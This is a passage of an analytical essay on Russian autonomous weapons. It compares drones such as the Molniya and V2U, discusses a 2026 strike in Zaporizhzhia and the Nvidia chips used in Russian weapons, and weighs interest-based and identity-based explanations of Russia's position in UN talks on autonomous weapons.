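Much of the disagreement about Russian AI comes from confusing three tasks: navigation, terminal guidance and target selection. Navigation is finding the way, for instance by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain when the enemy jams satellite signals. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) point out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used this technique in the 1980s. Terminal guidance is steering through the last stretch to a target that an operator has picked. Target selection is deciding what to hit, and only automating this task makes a weapon an autonomous weapon system (AWS).

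The Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, shows how limited terminal guidance can be. The operator locks on to a target in the video picture. Software then tracks the moving shape by its contrast with the background and corrects the drone's course, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Bondar, the standard system follows whatever the operator marked and cannot distinguish an armoured vehicle from anything else.

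The table puts together what Bondar and the press accounts report about five weapons.

| Weapon | Navigation | Terminal guidance | Choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Coordinates from a ground station | Software assists; reliability disputed | Operator |
| Standard Molniya | Operator | Software, after the operator locks on | Operator |
| Shahed with camera, June 2025 | Video link to an operator | Software | Possibly software |
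| V2U without modem, late 2025 | Software, camera and laser altimeter | Software | Software |
| Experimental Molniya, mid-2026 | Software and stored terrain images | Software | Operator picks the site, software the object |

### The V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

The V2U is a small loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Stepanenko's report describes what is almost certainly the same drone, which Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 times a day in tests by May 2025. It reportedly detected and selected targets by itself and needed no human authorisation to strike. The drones Ukraine intercepted that June and July still had mobile network modems, so an operator could in principle have intervened. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment. This change is the main reason Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous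 system in combat.

Some other reports about the V2U rest on weaker evidence. In May 2025, a group of seven drones reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Analysts think the drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though Bondar herself calls this an inference.

The best-documented case came a year later, on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, as Kramer (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, gives the Ukrainian investigators' reasons for calling the drone autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for an operator's signals. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It carried a Jetson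 Orin, a small computer that the American firm Nvidia makes for robots. Its memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the code, which they said listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

According to this account, operators sent the drone to the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. The software's choice was narrow, since a person had already decided to attack a civilian site, but the drone still meets the usual definition of an AWS because no one selected or approved the particular object. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and never reached its target, which counts against claims of machine precision.

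The evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and the published report does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, although her report in April had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or if nobody had documented the deaths. The case is still much stronger than the one about the Kargu-2 in Libya, for which no one produced the code.

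### Did the gap widen?

In 2023 Nadibaidze expected the gap between Russia's claims and its weapons to grow, because sanctions, a damaged economy and the departure of specialists would hold the country back. Much of that reasoning has held up. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, cites an assessment by a Russian government-backed centre that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. By 2030, Russia hopes to master a chipmaking method that dates from 2011. One Russian firm markets a computer as the country's most powerful AI platform, but it runs on Intel and Nvidia processors whose export to Russia is banned.

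The prediction itself has held up less well, because the drones turned out not to need advanced chips. Nvidia's Jetson Orin module costs a few hundred dollars and is sold openly by resellers that Nvidia says it cannot track. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the module in the Molniya, the V2U, a Shahed-136 and the new S-71M cruise missile. The one in the missile dates from March 2025, three years after the West tightened its export controls. The module's role in the missile is less certain, because the chip alone cannot show whether the software selects targets.

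American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory in Bondar's sample, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of the components overall. Bondar counted parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, so these figures are compatible with the Ukrainian government's estimate that some 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons pass through China on their way to Russia.

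The war also gave Russian developers a chance to collect training data they had lacked. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, an early assessment that Nadibaidze cited, said the equipment NATO was sending to Kyiv offered Russia its best opportunity yet to gather such data for new models. By 2026 Bondar was reporting that ZALA appeared to have retrained the Lancet's software on larger sets of images, including images of Western vehicles.

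Production has grown most for the simplest drones. Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages, and the state paid for mass production after they proved effective at the front. An early model cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Bondar says that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions. In August 2025 a defence-industry source told the state news agency TASS that all new drone models in the combat zone could lock on to targets automatically. Nadibaidze warned about unsupported claims of this kind, though by then this one was no longer absurd.

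Some analysts still considered battlefield AI marginal in 2025. Stepanenko wrote that June that neither side had used AI drones at scale. She did not count machine vision as full AI, because drones using it could not distinguish targets independently, and she noted that both armies had turned to drones on fibre-optic cables because the software was unreliable. Sokolov wrote in January 2026 that Russia was mastering "industrial-scale" tactical automation. Their assessments differ partly because he wrote seven months later, but mostly because they count different things. Russia now has large numbers of drones with terminal guidance. The evidence that Russian drones select their own targets consists of the V2U, an experimental version of the Molniya and perhaps some Shaheds, and nobody outside Russia knows how many of these drones do so.

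The gap did widen in other parts of the industry, much as Nadibaidze expected. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a drone maker that was one of the pre-war successes outside Rostec, presented a combat aircraft that was supposed to direct a swarm of ten smaller drones. The aircraft was still in development in 2024, and Bondar found no evidence that anyone had deployed such a swarm. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

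### From weapons to norms

In the 2023 comparison, Bode and colleagues argue that designers make value judgements when they write a target profile, the set of features (such as weight, sound or radar signature) by which a sensor identifies a target. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but also matches things that nobody meant to attack. These decisions are seldom public. Someone in Russia apparently decided that a drone should learn to recognise petrol station equipment, and outsiders know this only because the module in Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted.

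The authors also list what an operator needs for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system reaches its decisions, enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choice. The operator of a standard Molniya can meet some of these conditions until lock-on. The operator of an experimental Molniya without a radio cannot question its choices after launch.

It is harder to say whether a norm is forming. One army's conduct alone does not make a norm, and most governments at Geneva object to weapons that choose their own targets. Terminal guidance is closer to becoming a norm, because both sides already use it routinely and few states object. But Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Speaking about both sides of the war, Bode told Business Insider that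 she worried about the rush to put military AI on the battlefield "without really thinking about the long-term consequences".

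## Why Russia acts this way: interests or great-power identity

Russia is putting more autonomy into its weapons, so it has an obvious reason to oppose limits on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze accepts this reason, but in her 2022 article in *Contemporary Security Policy* she argues that Russian diplomats are also defending an idea of Russia as a great power, and that this idea shapes what Russian leaders count as an interest.

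### The case from interests

Russia is behind the United States and China in AI, and nobody yet knows which military uses will matter most. A treaty could rule some of them out before Russian forces had tried them. Kozyulin, the PIR Center analyst, warned in 2019 that on military AI "today's savings could result in a catastrophic strategic loss tomorrow", and the same reasoning applies to a ban. Russia can also easily avoid new restrictions, because under the consensus rule it only has to object. According to *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study from the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, Russian leaders are pursuing defence AI with growing urgency and have long seen advanced technology as a foundation of military effectiveness.

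Two Russian analysts, Markotkin and Chernenko, in 2020 attributed Russia's position to lobbying for the country's defence companies, and wrote that most countries that make unmanned vehicles do the same. In her report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Nadibaidze lists the shortage of soldiers among Russia's domestic motives. Other analysts add that personnel are expensive and that commanders worry about disloyalty and incompetence in the lower ranks.

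The war has strengthened these motives. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) reported that combat in Ukraine had made AI for drones, especially for command and reconnaissance, a main concern of Russian military research. The Defence Ministry also wants AI to analyse data and advise commanders. A treaty on AWS would not affect most of these uses, so Russia has less at stake in Geneva than its overall interest in military AI suggests. The weapons most at risk from a treaty are those like the V2U, which can keep attacking when jamming cuts off the operator. This ability is worth protecting for Russia because its army faces heavy jamming and has too few people.

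Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explained Russia's vague definition of autonomous weapons in similar terms, as a way "to keep as much room for maneuver as possible". Russia's long refusal to accept even a voluntary code of conduct is harder to explain by interests, since a code would have prohibited nothing. Moscow may have feared that voluntary rules would become binding, but other opponents of a treaty had the same reason for fear and were willing to accept a code.

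### What Nadibaidze means by identity

Nadibaidze works in the constructivist tradition of international relations, which holds that a state's interests depend partly on its leaders' ideas about what kind of state it is. She finds two parts of Russia's great-power identity in its policy on autonomous weapons.

One is multipolarity, the belief that the world is, and should be, divided among several centres of power instead of dominated by the United States. In 2000 Putin, then acting president, signed a National Security Concept that made it a national interest to strengthen Russia as a great power and one of the centres of a multipolar world. Sovereignty is central to this belief, because a "pole" must be able to run its affairs without interference.

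The other part is equal participation, which means that Russia expects the other great powers to treat it as a country whose agreement they need. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in 2020 that even Western governments admitted it was "difficult, if not impossible, to solve problems in the world without Russia". Nadibaidze thinks Russian diplomats mainly want equality with the United States and the other great powers, though they often speak of equality among all states. The consensus rule helps Russia pursue this aim in the same way as its veto in the UN Security Council does.

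Nadibaidze interpreted Russia's CCW statements in light of these ideas, rather than searching for words such as "multipolarity" or counting how often they appeared. She argues that identity guides Russia's position alongside material interests and makes that position seem natural to Russian leaders, but she does not claim "linear causality" between identity and policy.

She organises the evidence under three themes:

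- **Global governance.** Russia fears that a group of states will write definitions to suit itself. Its delegate Vladimir Yermakov had made the same complaint in 2017 about the ban on cluster munitions, whose authors he accused of "trying to preserve their one-sided military and technical advantages".
- **Human control.** Russia wants each state to set its own standard, which Nadibaidze connects with its insistence on sovereignty and non-interference.
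- **Technology.** Russia presents autonomy as beneficial and warns against rules that would fix one group's view of it. It also wants the experts who define LAWS to come from all parts of the world. Nadibaidze takes this as a hint of opposition to an order led by the United States.

The evidence on technology is the weakest. "Equitable geographical representation", the phrase Russia used about the experts, is standard language among UN delegations of every kind. The complaint about cluster munitions is better evidence, because it shows the same suspicion in a dispute unrelated to AI. But Russia also had an interest in that dispute, since it wanted to keep its cluster munitions.

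More generally, a government with purely material motives would also talk about sovereignty, balance and the hidden agendas of others, because those are respectable grounds for refusing a treaty. Studying public statements can therefore show that Russia's position fits its self-image, but not that Russia would have acted differently with a different self-image.

### Would a country that is behind want limits?

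Nadibaidze's main objection to a purely interest-based explanation is that it predicts the wrong policy. She argues that if Russian leaders cared only about relative power and believed they were behind, they would have supported some limits to slow their competitors.

This would be true if the limits were likely to bind Russia's competitors. But the United States also opposed a treaty, so a ban that Russia joined might have restrained Russia but not American programmes. Even if the United States had joined, compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors can rarely tell from a drone's hardware whether its software chooses targets.

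A country may also refuse limits because it is behind and hopes to catch up. France and China stayed out of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Their programmes were years behind those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and they needed tests to develop their weapons.

Russia trails badly in chips and large AI models, but it is doubtful that this puts it behind in autonomous weapons. The experimental Molniya drone runs on a cheap commercial module, and a state that is weak in AI generally can still expect to gain from cheap drones that find their own targets.

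Nadibaidze says a country that is behind in military technology should seek to ban the weapons in question, and Russia has sometimes done so. In 2008 it joined China in proposing a binding treaty against weapons in outer space, where both feared American superiority. This example supports the interest-based view more than hers, because Russian leaders considered their country a great power then too and still asked for a ban that suited them.

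A further problem for Nadibaidze's account is that the United States, India and Israel have all resisted a treaty without sharing Russia's grievance about its place in the world. Like Russia, they develop advanced weapons and want to keep their options open, so a government can adopt this policy without having Russia's self-image. That self-image may still be part of Russia's motive, since governments can adopt the same position for different reasons, but there is little reason to think that Russia would have signed a treaty if it had a more modest view of itself.

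Like Russia, other powers connect AI with their place in the world. A study presented by the British International Studies Association (BISA) compared 81 official documents on AI that the United States, China and the EU published between 2016 and mid-2023. It relates the AI narratives of all three to broader ideas about world order, identity and leadership. Yet France, Germany and Italy asked for a strict negotiating mandate in 2026, while the United States resisted binding rules, so ambitious language about leadership in AI is evidently compatible with either policy.

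Nadibaidze's theory is more useful for explaining how Russia opposes new rules. In March 2022 the Russian delegation obstructed the GGE over what it considered discriminatory treatment. In November 2026 it held up meetings over the speaking rights of observers and drew criticism even from the United States. Neither dispute protected any Russian weapon, and both make more sense if Russian diplomats care about status for its own sake. But Russia also wanted to stop the EU from condemning its war at every meeting, which is an ordinary interest. Interests are enough to explain why Russia rejects a binding treaty, but identity probably helps to explain why it picks fights that lose it support and gain it so little.

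### Her forecast and her advice

In 2022 Nadibaidze expected Russia to hold its position, because beliefs about the country's place in the world are harder to change than practical calculations. Russia's refusal to "negotiate" in November 2026 matched her forecast but doesn't confirm her explanation, since someone who attributed the policy to the arms industry or the shortage of soldiers would have predicted the same refusal. The war strengthened both of those motives.

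Russia softened its position slightly in 2026. It had once opposed even a code of conduct, but it let the GGE adopt a non-binding text and then accepted a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. A calculation of interests explains this change better than a fixed identity does, because Russia could still block anything it had conceded.

Nadibaidze also thought Russia would stay out of any treaty process that denied it a veto. Its votes against the General Assembly's resolutions suggest that it would, although those resolutions did not open treaty negotiations. She still saw some value in a treaty without Russia, because it could set a standard of acceptable conduct and so make autonomous weapons harder to produce, use and sell, even for states that had not signed.

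Nadibaidze advised those who wanted a ban within the CCW to talk less about humanitarian concerns and more about security. Russian officials suspect that other states use humanitarian arguments to disguise their own interests, but they see Russia as a guarantor of global security alongside the other nuclear powers. Campaigners could therefore stress the danger that hacking, faulty training data and software failures would escalate a crisis or undermine nuclear deterrence.

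Nobody has properly tested this advice in Geneva. The 2026 mandate places the future instrument under IHL, as expected, because the treaty behind the mandate is itself part of IHL. A security-based negotiation might have to move to another forum, which Russia opposes.

New START, a treaty outside the CCW that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was based on security arguments and gave Russia equal status with the United States. Putin still suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 because of the quarrel over Ukraine. This suggests that a new argument for limits on drones was unlikely to succeed during the war.

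### The leadership's story about AI

In her 2024 article, *Technology in the Quest for Status*, Nadibaidze turned from diplomats at the UN to Russia's leaders, asking why they kept promising success in AI when the country's capabilities fell so far short. She searched the websites of the president, the government and the news agencies Interfax, RIA Novosti and TASS for the Russian term for artificial intelligence, then selected by hand the items connected with political and military leaders.

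Nadibaidze studied pictures and videos as well as texts. She included robots because AI is so often depicted as a humanlike robot. Her sources include footage of robots at an investment forum, 2021 postage stamps on Russian technical achievements, and an orchestral performance in Vladivostok of a symphony reportedly "created" by a neural network from the state-controlled company Sber. This material shows what the state wants people to admire, though it is poor evidence of what Russian technology can do.

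Nadibaidze found three themes in this material, each tied to the leadership's idea of a great power: Russia must be able to compete with other powers, modernise and achieve technological sovereignty. The state is the hero of the story, guiding the country towards leadership in AI despite obstacles.

A story of this kind can accommodate bad news by presenting backwardness and sanctions as difficulties for the state to overcome, which makes the state's leadership seem more necessary. In 2019 Russia's Security Council admitted that the country lagged in robotics and AI, and a deputy prime minister said it was 100 years behind the world's leading economies. Soon after the invasion of Ukraine brought new sanctions, Putin said that the Soviet Union had always lived under sanctions and had succeeded anyway.

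Nadibaidze uses the concept of ontological security to explain why Russia's story about AI persists despite the facts. Ontological security is a state's sense of having a stable identity, as distinct from its physical safety. Russian leaders see their country as a great power but cannot be sure that others agree, and the story helps them keep that self-image in uncertain times. AI suits this purpose because the term is vague and the promised success is always some years away.

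A simpler possibility is that officials keep making promises because promises bring in money and please superiors, and because state media are unlikely to check them. Officials would then keep telling the story even if no one's sense of identity depended on it. Speeches and photographs do not show what leaders believe in private, so they cannot settle the question. Solovyeva and Yablokov think the leaders do believe the story. They trace Putin's anti-Western course partly to the Kremlin's faith in Russian technology and the arms industry, and connect it with his 2018 speech, in which a video showed missiles flying towards the east coast of the United States. If they are right, the story affects decisions about war as well as publicity.

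### Sovereign AI in 2025 and 2026

Technological sovereignty has since become the most prominent of the three themes. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports that Putin called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous, and inadmissible" at a conference in November 2023. He promised a more ambitious national strategy, with money for supercomputers and education. In November 2025, he announced an "AI headquarters" to help develop Russian-made AI faster, according to Sokolov.

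*Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty* (Ignatov and Kerimi, 2025) describes a policy that treats AI as a national security issue and increases state control over it. Ignatov works at a Russian presidential academy, so this description does not come only from the Kremlin's opponents.

Russia also pursues this policy through legislation. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* reports that a law on data centres took effect in March 2026, and accuses Russia of using its AI legislation to impose state ideology and spread propaganda. The organisation campaigns for Ukraine, so its account of Russian motives should be treated with some caution. But if the account is broadly right, "sovereignty" now covers the answers Russians get from AI as well as the origin of the chips, and Nadibaidze's theme of technological independence captures only part of that meaning.

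Sanctions have also given the policy a practical purpose. Even a government unconcerned about its status would want its own chips if its enemies could cut off the supply. But Nadibaidze's theory explains Russian officials' boasting better than material need does. They claim "AI sovereignty" while the industry depends on smuggled Western hardware, although admitting the dependence would make a better case for spending money to end it.

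### American and Russian language on nuclear stability

Boasts about AI also have a foreign audience. In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) compared how American and Russian officials talk about military AI. Strategic stability broadly means that nuclear powers have no incentive to start an armed conflict with one another. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred AI's effects on strategic stability from the technology itself. Nadibaidze and Miotto argue that these effects also depend on what policymakers believe about AI and about each other. Their title adapts the constructivist Alexander Wendt's remark that anarchy is what states make of it.

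In their account, official language increases mutual suspicion. When one government calls AI decisive and promises to lead in it, the other can see this as hostile intent and use it to justify its own programme, which then confirms the first government's fears. Similarly, Russia cited American missile defences as the reason for new nuclear delivery vehicles, and the United States cited those vehicles to justify developing its own arsenal. The risk of error is greater with AI because foreign planners cannot easily tell which Russian claims are empty.

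Azin, Hedayati Shahidani and Jansiz (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Stability*, also describe a "competitive cycle of misperceptions" between the two countries, which the war in Ukraine has made worse. Their approach is so similar to the 2023 study's that their agreement with it adds little independent support.

Suspicion is sometimes justified, however. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* puts more weight on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is that its forces would survive, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Nadibaidze and Miotto would emphasise that this confidence is a belief, but it depends on submarines and missiles as well as on what governments say. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration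 and interaction with nuclear command and control* reports that Russian writers worry about AI-enabled drones being used against nuclear forces. If drones were capable of such attacks, softer language from Washington would not remove that worry.

Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes measures to make military AI more transparent and predictable, modeled on the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. To take part honestly, Russia would have to tell its rivals which of its weapons can select their own targets.
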